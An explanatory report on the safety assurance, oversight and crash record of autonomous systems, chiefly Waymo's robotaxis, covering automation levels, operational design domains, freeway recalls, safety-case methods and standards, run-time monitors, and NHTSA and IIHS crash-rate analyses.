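# Deploying autonomous systems at scale: safety assurance, oversight, liability and regulation

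## What are autonomous systems, and where are they deployed?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. The driverless taxi is the best-known example. Others inspect mines and undersea pipelines, fly parcels to customers or carry supplies around hospitals. Software agents, which have no physical body, use tools and online accounts to carry out tasks over many steps. Most of the evidence and public debate is about driverless cars, because they share streets with people who never agreed to take part and because some regulators require their operators to hand over data.

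### Automation and autonomy

Engineers call a machine automated if it does a fixed task in conditions that its designers listed beforehand. London's Docklands Light Railway, for example, has carried passengers without a driver since 1987, on a track that no other traffic uses. *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020), the National Engineering Policy Centre's summary of a British expert roundtable, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones by their predictability. Cruise control, automatic train doors and the fly-by-wire software in airliners are automated because they always give the same output for the same input, whereas an autonomous system adapts to circumstances, so its output may differ.

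That test is useful but slightly too simple. A trained neural network with frozen settings can be as repeatable as cruise control if it receives exactly the same camera images twice, although this can't be arranged on a real street. The practical difference is that an engineer can list the few inputs that matter to cruise control and test across their whole range, but can't list every arrangement of cones, cyclists and police officers that a driverless car will meet. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, run into situations they have "no script to handle".

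The same difficulty arises far from roads. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) collects case studies from a workshop of about thirty researchers. One is about a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and the radio link may drop. If it does, the drone has to retrace its path and land by itself, and in the worst case a mistake could start a fire or an explosion. Another is about an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable by sonar, through currents that its designers can model only in part. Both jobs call for autonomy because people cannot easily go there or stay in contact, which also makes it hard for a person to step in when something goes wrong. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of such systems an unsolved problem. They also describe a trade-off for developers between explicit rules,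 which are easier to inspect and verify, and machine-learned components, which cope better with large, messy problems.

### The automation levels

Autonomy comes in degrees. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published the usual scale for road vehicles in 2014. It sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5 by how they divide the work between person and machine. In the table, "fallback" means dealing with a failure or with conditions the system cannot handle.

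| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when asked | Stated conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Stated conditions |
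| 5 | System | System | System | Everywhere a person could drive |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, as sold to private owners, is a Level 2 feature despite its name. It can steer, brake and follow a route on almost any kind of road, but the owner is still the driver, both legally and in engineering terms, and must watch throughout and correct its mistakes.

At Level 3, the system monitors the road, but the driver remains the fallback. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 feature for highway traffic jams at up to 40 miles per hour. The driver could look away from the road but had to take over when the car signaled. This arrangement is awkward because someone who has spent twenty minutes reading must work out in a few seconds what is happening around the car. Mercedes withdrew the feature in January 2026 and turned to a new Level 2 product instead.

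A Waymo robotaxi works at Level 4. The person in the back seat has no driving duties, and the front seat may be empty. If something fails, the automated driving system (the hardware and software that do all the driving) has to bring the car to safety without anyone's help. Nobody has yet built a Level 5 system.

A vehicle's automation level defines who must watch the road and who must respond when something goes wrong. People can mistake it for a measure of skill, but a Level 2 car may handle more kinds of road than a Level 4 robotaxi that never leaves one city. The level can also change during a trip. For example, a car may run at Level 3 in a slow traffic jam and drop to Level 2 once traffic speeds up.

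### One ride and a closed road

The "stated conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain, which covers the places, roads, weather and speeds in which a developer has designed a system to work. A robotaxi app will accept a trip from San Francisco to San Mateo, some twenty miles down the freeway, only if both ends lie inside the service area, the part of the domain that customers can see on a map. Service areas vary widely in size. In October 2026, Waymo opened its airport service in Las Vegas with a zone of 24 square miles, and a week later it added nearly 250 square miles across five other markets.

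Road type is also part of the domain, and Waymo adds road types separately. In Dallas, the company first opened its service to the public on city streets. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes driverless testing on the Dallas freeways as "the final step" before passengers could use them. Weather is part of the domain too, and storms in the San Francisco Bay Area led Waymo to pause its service there for about two days in November.

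Halfway to San Mateo, the car reaches a row of cones where a road crew has closed the freeway. If the system detects the closure in time, it can plan another route and leave by an earlier exit. If it finds no clear way through, it can request remote assistance, in which a worker elsewhere gives advice or permission while the car continues to drive itself. If that also fails, the car must reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue safely. Where it stops matters as well, because a wide shoulder is usually adequate, but stopping in a live lane at night may put the passenger in more danger than driving slowly would.

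All of this depends on the car detecting the closure. When freeway lanes close, they fall outside the operational design domain, and no stored map shows the new boundary. Waymo's cars have repeatedly missed that boundary. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that several had driven past ramp-closure signs and into the construction zones. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months and resumed at the end of July, but the problem came back. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an online case database, the California Department of Motor Vehicles found that three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. A fourth had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic.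 The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that a California regulator barred robotaxis from the state's freeways, and that Waymo soon suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo then filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. A recall is a formal duty to remedy a safety defect, and for a driverless fleet the remedy is often a software update. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from that fault and was still working on a remedy when it filed. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, as Rivers (2026) explained in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The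 Same Day*. Within about ten days, a regulator's order and then Waymo's own decision had shrunk the operational design domain of the whole fleet.

### The parties

A human driver carries most duties alone, but in the San Mateo ride they are split among many parties. The developer, here Waymo, writes the driving software and chooses the sensors. The manufacturer builds the vehicle. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) names Waymo's suppliers as Hyundai and Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely. The fleet operator runs the daily service, with depot staff who clean and charge the cars. Waymo shares that role in some cities, including Austin and Atlanta, where passengers book its cars through Uber. Tesla, by contrast, both develops the system and builds the car, and a private owner supervises it.

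Remote workers respond when the cars request help. Passengers accept some risk in exchange for a ride, while pedestrians, other drivers, road crews and officers directing traffic bear risk without getting a ride in return. Insurers price the risk and pay claims. Regulators decide what may operate and where. In California, a robotaxi company answers to at least three regulators: NHTSA for vehicle defects, the Department of Motor Vehicles for permission to drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to carry passengers.

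### How much is running in late 2026

The utilities commission also publishes the best official count of rides. Using its data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, the highest monthly total so far. That is about 51,000 a day, about 50 percent more than a year earlier. But the total for the quarter was 4.08 million rides, 3 percent fewer than in the previous quarter.

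Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, up 18 percent, but 47.9 percent of those miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new territory. Empty miles matter when weighing risks against benefits, because they expose other road users to some risk without transporting anyone.

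National figures come only from company statements and press counts. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. In November 2026 its public figure was still "over half a million". FutureSearch, a forecasting site that collects such disclosures, estimates the real number at between 550,000 and 700,000, because weekly driverless miles had risen by about half since the spring, to 6 million. If that is right, California accounts for between half and two-thirds of Waymo's rides.

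The fleet is easier to count, since a recall notice has to state how many vehicles it covers. June's recall covered 3,871 and November's covered all 4,488. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg breakdown of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but only a few dozen each in Denver and San Antonio. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) lists 14 cities at the start of September, and by late October there were 15. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and has announced plans for Toronto and Madrid.

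Tesla is the rival Americans hear most about, but it began driverless rides only in 2025 and runs far fewer than Waymo. According to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026), the territory Waymo added in that one week of October was about as large as Tesla's entire Houston zone. The closest match in ride volume has been the Chinese company Baidu, which reported 3.1 million driverless rides on its Apollo Go service for the third quarter of 2025. That is roughly 240,000 a week, near the level Waymo had reached that spring. Another Chinese company, Pony AI, plans to put 2,000 robotaxis on European roads with Uber, The Star reported in August 2026.

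Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. By that autumn it had reported 100,000 driverless miles, less than Waymo's fleet now covers in half a day. Zipline's delivery drones passed one million commercial deliveries in April 2024. Diligent Robotics reports that its mobile robots have made more than 1.25 million autonomous deliveries inside hospitals, a figure repeated in *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026). These totals aren't directly comparable, because the risks of carrying a vial down a corridor are very different from those of driving a truck on an interstate.

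Deployment on this scale raises three questions, all of which apply to the cars that drove into the roadworks. Is the system safe enough to operate there, and how would anyone know? Who is monitoring it, and could that person intervene in time? If one of the cars had hit a road worker, who would have been responsible?

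## How can a developer show that a system is safe before release?

Developers test driverless cars in traffic with a trained driver behind the wheel, and count the crashes. These tests expose many faults, but fatal crashes are so rare that no affordable amount of test driving can show whether a car is less likely than a human driver to kill someone. Developers therefore also collect other kinds of evidence, and combine it all in a written argument called a safety case.

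### Why test driving is not enough

Suppose that deaths occur at random in a fleet's crashes, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance that the fleet drives n miles without a death is then e^(−rn), so a dangerous fleet can get through a long test by luck. A developer who wants to show with confidence C that the rate is below r must drive far enough to make such luck unlikely. A fleet with a true rate of r should have a chance of only 1 − C of finishing the test with a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the zero-event formula:

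n = −ln(1 − C) / r

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that, an autonomous fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This figure is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile.

The best-known version of this calculation appears in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. That is a minimum, because it assumes no one dies during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

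A clean record over 275 million miles would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. To show that it is better, the developer needs enough deaths to compare two rates. If the fleet's true rate is λ, the required distance is roughly

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (r − λ))²

The confidence level sets z₁ (1.645 for 95 percent), and the chance that the test will detect a real improvement sets z₂ (0.842 for 80 percent). With these values, a fleet that is 20 percent safer than human drivers must drive more than 11 billion miles to show it. If the developer accepts a 50 percent chance of missing the improvement, the requirement falls to 5 billion. For a fleet that is only 5 percent safer, it rises to 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

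Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for less serious outcomes. All figures below are for 95 percent confidence, and the last column also assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a 20 percent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
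| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Waymo's fleet now covers about 6 million driverless miles a week, so it could drive 161 million miles in six months. Driving 11 billion miles would still take it about 36 years. The developer also needs the evidence before release, when the fleet is small. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports just over 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, about 7 percent of the 275 million. For most of those miles, a trained operator sat in the driver's seat and could step in before a crash.

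NetChoice, a technology trade group, put Waymo's total in 2026 at 220.6 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the car or in control of it. At the current pace, the fleet would reach 275 million about nine weeks later. Those miles allow useful comparisons of ordinary crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, reports a crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. But Waymo drove most of those miles after it had started carrying the public, so they can't have justified the decision to start. The formula also assumes one constant rate, but the software changed many times over those miles.

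*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, fairly objects that this way of counting ignores everything developers know about a car besides its mileage. Engineers have already taken many precautions, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence they had beforehand.

How confident an engineer should be in a car's safety after a fleet has driven many miles depends partly on how confident they were beforehand. Suppose a car's death rate is either half or twice the human rate, and the fleet then drives 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who began by giving the two possibilities equal odds should now be 84 percent sure that the car is the safer kind, while one who began 90 percent sure should now be 98 percent sure. Most of the second engineer's confidence came from work done before the driving began, and a safety case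 sets out that work.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) notes that industries often did this kind of analysis only after a disaster. Developers of driverless cars now prepare a safety case before release, and some regulators require one.

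A safety case starts from a top claim about the safety of a particular system in particular conditions. Sub-claims divide it into parts that someone can check, and each of these rests on evidence such as test results or calculations. The case also records its assumptions, because the evidence may mean little if one of them is false. It should also include any evidence that suggests a claim is wrong, such as failed tests and near misses.

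Take a robotaxi approaching a marked pedestrian crossing that has no traffic lights. The top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe at such crossings on streets with a 25 mph limit, by day or night, in dry weather or rain. What counts as "acceptably" is a separate decision, and the case needs an answer to it from somewhere. Four sub-claims could support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
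|---|---|---|
| The developer knows how an approach can become dangerous | Hazard analysis, crash records, road logs | Streets in the service area resemble those in the logs |
| The car approaches slowly enough to stop | Braking tests, speed logs | The brakes can slow the car by at least 4 meters per second every second on a wet road |
| The car detects a pedestrian in time | Track tests with dummies, labeled camera footage | Braking begins within half a second of the pedestrian coming into view |
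| The car stays safe if a sensor fails | Tests in which engineers disable sensors | Only one sensor fails at a time |

The second sub-claim can be turned into a speed limit. Suppose a parked van hides the curb, so that a pedestrian comes into view only when the car is 12 meters away. At speed v, the car travels 0.5v meters before it starts to brake and v²/(2 × 4) meters while braking. The two distances must add up to no more than 12 meters:

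0.5v + v²/8 ≤ 12

The highest speed that satisfies this is 8 meters per second, or about 18 mph. The safety case can therefore include a rule that the car must approach a crossing at no more than that speed when a parked vehicle hides the curb.

Now suppose that in track tests at dusk, the car sometimes does not detect a dummy in dark clothing until it is 9 meters away. This is evidence against the third sub-claim and undermines the 18 mph rule. The developer can improve the detector, lower the limit to 15 mph or stop operating at dusk. Averaging the dusk results with the good daytime ones would hide the problem.

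### What the standards ask for

Three standards cover most of this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, such as a broken sensor cable or a bug that freezes the brake controller. Engineers rate each hazard on how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the people involved could avoid that harm. Worse ratings require stricter design and testing. The last factor, controllability, is hard to apply to a robotaxi because nobody on board can take the wheel.

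ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to identify conditions that trigger unsafe behavior and show through testing that the car handles them. It must also search for dangerous scenarios it doesn't yet know about, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

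UL 4600, a standard from the American safety-standards organization UL, calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It also covers hazards away from the road, such as those during charging, towing and maintenance. It sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate, so the developer has to argue that its own targets are good enough.

A robotaxi could have flawless electronics, which is the aim of ISO 26262, and still fail to recognize someone in a wheelchair. ISO 21448 addresses that kind of failure, but it is difficult to find in a neural network. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) argue that ISO 26262 in particular assumes predictable software and conditions that engineers can specify in advance. The newer PAS 8800 adds safety requirements for the AI parts of a road vehicle. According to Hodge and colleagues,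 it sets goals for developers but does not prescribe how to meet them.

### SACE's eight stages

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, gives more detailed help with method. It divides the work into eight stages, each of which produces one part of the safety argument. The stages run alongside the design work, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a late discovery. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the last stage.

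In **Stage 1**, the team defines the operating context: what the system does by itself, where it does it and what situations it will meet there. If the description of a shuttle bus's surroundings mentions only "people", the team may overlook how differently children and adults behave. An office robot's description needs to include what the walls are made of, because some sensors can't detect glass. But too much detail creates more combinations than anyone can analyze.

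**Stage 2** looks for hazardous scenarios. The team takes each decision that the system makes and compares what is really there with what the system has detected. For the crossing, part of the analysis would look like this:

| Pedestrian present? | Car detects one? | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Continues | Possible collision with the pedestrian |
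| Yes | No | Continues | Possible collision with the pedestrian |
| No | Yes | Brakes hard | Possible rear-end crash |
| No | No | Continues | Safe |

A developer can make the detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer pedestrians, but the car will then brake more often for people who aren't there.

In **Stage 3**, the team turns these dangers into requirements for the whole vehicle, such as the 18 mph rule. It can also define a smaller operating domain for use after a failure. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed, using only its short-range sensors.

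In **Stage 4**, the team breaks each requirement into smaller ones for the parts that must meet it. In the crossing example, the half second before braking has to cover detection, planning and the response of the brakes, so each gets a share of that time. Something can easily get lost in this step, so the team has to explain why meeting all the smaller requirements still means meeting the original one.

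**Stage 5** covers the design. Hawkins and colleagues recommend backup components, but warn that identical ones share the same weaknesses. Low sun can blind two cameras of the same model at once, while a radar beside them would keep working. In **Stage 6**, the team checks the chosen design for new failures by working through prompts such as "less", "part of" and "other than". At a crossing, these might lead the team to consider a car that detects one pedestrian when there are two, or a stroller but not the parent pushing it.

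**Stage 7** deals with a system that leaves its operational design domain, as Waymo's cars did when they drove into closed freeway lanes. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car approved only for freeways meets lane closures and a diversion onto a minor road. The car has to detect that it has reached the boundary of its domain, often from indirect signs. It may be unable to measure rainfall precisely, for example, but it can treat the fastest wiper setting as a sign of too much rain. The team also has to decide what the car should do next and show that the car can do it.

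In **Stage 8**, developers check that the system meets its requirements, using tests, mathematical proof or both. A proof covers every case within a model, which no set of tests can do. For example, engineers might prove that the car always obeys the 18 mph rule once it has detected a parked van. That proof doesn't show how reliably the car detects vans, so Hawkins and colleagues advise combining proofs with tests.

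By design, SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, applies to a single system rather than a fleet, and does not cover the period after release.

### Tests, simulation and monitors

Most of the evidence comes from scenario tests. Engineers first describe a situation in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". They give each variable a range, such as a walking speed between 0.5 and 3 meters per second, then choose exact values and run the test. Ten variables with ten values each produce ten billion possible tests, so developers have to choose which to run, and random sampling mostly produces ordinary situations.

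Hodge and colleagues search for unusual test scenarios using a language model that runs on a laptop. The model reads the system's safety requirements and proposes scenarios, and a second model criticizes them. A simulator runs the revised scenarios and measures how the system performs. The program then either varies the scenarios that caused problems or tries something new. They report that this method finds more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods.

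Simulation lets developers run such tests cheaply and without endangering anyone. But a car may succeed only because the simulator leaves something out, such as the glare from a wet road, so developers have to validate the simulator as well as the car. They can run the same scenarios in simulation and on a test track, then compare when the car detects the pedestrian and where it stops. They can also feed recorded sensor data from real streets into the simulation. Even a crude simulator can help engineers find bugs, because they can investigate each failure, but they need a much more accurate one to count a simulated success as evidence of safety.

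Closed-course tests use the real vehicle, including its brakes and tires, with dummies in place of pedestrians. These tests are too slow to cover many scenarios, but they provide measurements that a simulator can't. The developer then releases the system in stages, typically starting on public roads with a trained driver, then removing the driver, then admitting passengers in a small area, and later adding more streets, weather conditions and vehicles.

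The value of releasing a system in stages depends on what the developer requires before each stage. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) criticizes the secrecy around those requirements for moving from test tracks to public roads and for removing safety drivers. When the requirements are secret, an outsider can't tell whether a developer expanded because the evidence supported it or to meet a schedule.

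These methods will miss some dangers, so developers also build in run-time monitors, which check the system while it operates. A simple monitor compares a car's behavior with fixed limits, such as 18 mph near a hidden curb. Hawkins and colleagues want the monitor to be independent of the component it checks, though it may use the same sensor data. They point out that choosing the right limits is one of the hardest parts. A monitor can also track trends that may warn of trouble, such as braking that gradually happens later.

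Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect because a neural network will produce an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and may do so with a high confidence score. One kind of monitor measures how far the network's internal representation of a new image lies from those of its training images. Another runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. When a monitor issues a warning, a self-driving car can slow down, request remote assistance or move to a minimal risk condition.

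These monitors have to be extremely reliable to be useful. A monitor that checks the camera image ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks will give one about every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's in November, each driving 12 hours a day, that is about 1,900 false alarms daily. If the car brakes sharply each time, the monitor becomes a hazard. Making it less sensitive reduces the false alarms, but it will then miss more of the strange scenes it is meant to catch. It may also miss an unusual scene made up of familiar objects. Traffic cones appear in plenty of training images, so the monitor may not flag a row of them across a freeway, even though the row changes where the car is allowed to go.

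### Waymo's published approach

Waymo has published more than most developers about how it combines this evidence. The top claim of its safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk", a term from the ISO standards. In their 2023 account, Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioral hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

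Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each group, with measurable indicators and targets. For driving behavior, it also checks that the criteria cover minor and severe outcomes, conflicts started by the car and by others, and operation with and without a fault. Some criteria concern averages across the fleet, and others concern single events. The single-event criteria are necessary because a fleet with an excellent average could still fail repeatedly in one situation that people handle easily, as Waymo's did with closed freeway lanes.

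*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new release. One compares how the software handles simulated emergencies with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. Another is the predicted number of collisions per million miles, estimated from real collisions and near misses and from simulations of how they could have turned out. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic law, pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop or get stuck where they shouldn't. The reviewers consider all twelve together. Favarò and colleagues think it is currently impossible to combine every source of risk into a single number, so the decision still rests partly on judgment.

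These papers show which questions Waymo asks before release, but not how well its cars must perform. The 2023 paper describes the method but leaves out the safety case itself. The 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) also acknowledged that the industry has not agreed on how to build the case for deployment. Two developers could therefore both claim a thorough safety case while holding their cars to very different standards.

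### How a safety case can fail

A developer can't protect against a danger it hasn't thought of, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every situation on an ordinary city street. But a developer can estimate how much it is still missing. For one of its criteria, Waymo considers how often new kinds of potentially severe scenario turn up. Under a simple statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once. If a developer has logged 10,000 dangerous encounters and 20 of them are the only ones of their kind, the next encounter has about a one in 500 chance of being a new kind. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so a log from city streets would be of little use for freeways.

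Learned components are harder to specify than conventional ones such as brakes, because nobody can write down a complete rule for which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. Developers instead measure how often the network is right on a large set of images. Hodge and colleagues warn that a good overall score can hide serious local failures. Suppose a detector finds 99.9 percent of pedestrians, and one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair. The detector could miss a fifth of all wheelchair users and still get that score if it found everyone else. Developers can look for such failures by testing each group separately, but only for groups they have thought to identify.

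Safety cases are also prone to confirmation bias. The people who write them usually work for the company that wants to release the product, and they set out to show that it is safe. They can easily collect supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Favarò and colleagues recognized this danger in 2023, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and presented the publication of Waymo's method as a partial answer. Publication helps critics spot a badly designed method, but they would also need to see the failed tests to know whether Waymo had applied a good method honestly.

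Independent assessment is a stronger safeguard. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that reviewers of high-risk designs may need to come from a different organization, while independent-minded colleagues may be enough for low-risk ones. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case program. The auditors read Waymo's policies, interviewed staff and checked that the company followed its own procedures. They concluded that the program met an industry best-practice guide and an international standard for assurance arguments. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has an orderly process but much weaker evidence that its cars are safe, because it examined how Waymo builds and manages its safety case. To test the case's conclusion that the cars are safe, an assessor would need access to the targets, the raw results and the failures.

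Even a sound case becomes outdated when the developer updates the software, moves into a new city or changes a sensor, because some of the old evidence no longer applies. Developers can detect this with safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the case. For the crossing, an indicator could be the share of approaches past a parked vehicle made at more than 18 mph, with a limit of one in 100,000. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

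Such indicators also avoid much of the problem with counting deaths. By the zero-event formula, a fleet needs only about 300,000 approaches without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that it is within the limit. If 4,488 cars each passed 20 such crossings a day, they would reach that number in less than four days. The result is useful only if speed at hidden curbs predicts harm, so developers still need to count crashes and injuries. Waymo uses both kinds of measure. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how monitoring after release shows whether the cars are meeting the measures used to approve them.

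After changing a system, the developer has to show again that it is safe. If each claim is linked to the parts and evidence that support it, engineers can see which claims to recheck. New tires, for example, affect the claim about stopping distance but not the one about detecting pedestrians. With learned software, it is harder to tell which claims a change affects. Retraining a network to recognize traffic cones may also change how it responds to people, so the developer should rerun the whole library of scenarios. Waymo compares the collisions predicted for each release with those predicted for earlier ones, taking into account the vehicle, location and planned fleet size.

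The freeway closures show how difficult it can be to show that a system is safe before release, even when the developer knows exactly which hazard it needs to fix. Waymo had a long pause in freeway driving in which to change the software and test it against that one hazard, but the problem came back.

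## What does the crash record of driverless cars show?

On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars have crashed far less often per mile than human drivers, and the difference is larger for crashes that injure someone. Two separate analyses of crash reports and a study of insurance claims reach this result. The record is still too short to show whether the cars also reduce deaths. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies because those companies don't publish enough about how far their cars drive.

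### Where the data come from

Most of the American data come from the Standing General Order on crash reporting, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order requires about a hundred named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The duty begins when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it doesn't accept the account.

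At first, operators of driverless cars had to report any contact that caused any damage, so many of the reports described scrapes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the threshold starting in June 2025. A company now has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The change mainly excludes minor crashes in which another driver bumps a robotaxi waiting at a light.

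Because of this change, a drop in the number of reports after June 2025 doesn't show that the cars improved. Airbag deployments are a better guide to trends, since companies had to report them before and after the change. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for.

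The largest gap in the crash data is mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, states that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the fleet grew quickly and the company's crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to under six in 2026. Without the mileage, the rise in crashes would make the cars look more dangerous.

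NHTSA has declined to close this gap for now. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency says the order provides early warning of defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

### The IIHS study

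Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which allowed researchers at IIHS to calculate a crash rate. But its crash reports weren't directly comparable with those of human drivers, who fail to report more than half of all crashes to the police, while Waymo had to report even a scratched bumper. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the same incident. They aimed to ignore the expensive sensors and the company name on the door, and at least two of the three had to agree on each case.

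| Step | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Reports from all companies, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Usable reports of real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

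Waymo's cars drove almost exactly 50 million miles without a driver in that period, so 64 crashes give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

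| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. The Phoenix comparison may make Waymo look slightly better than it is, because Arizona's threshold for a police report is $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. That threshold doesn't affect injury crashes, and Waymo had 81 percent fewer of those than human drivers in Phoenix.

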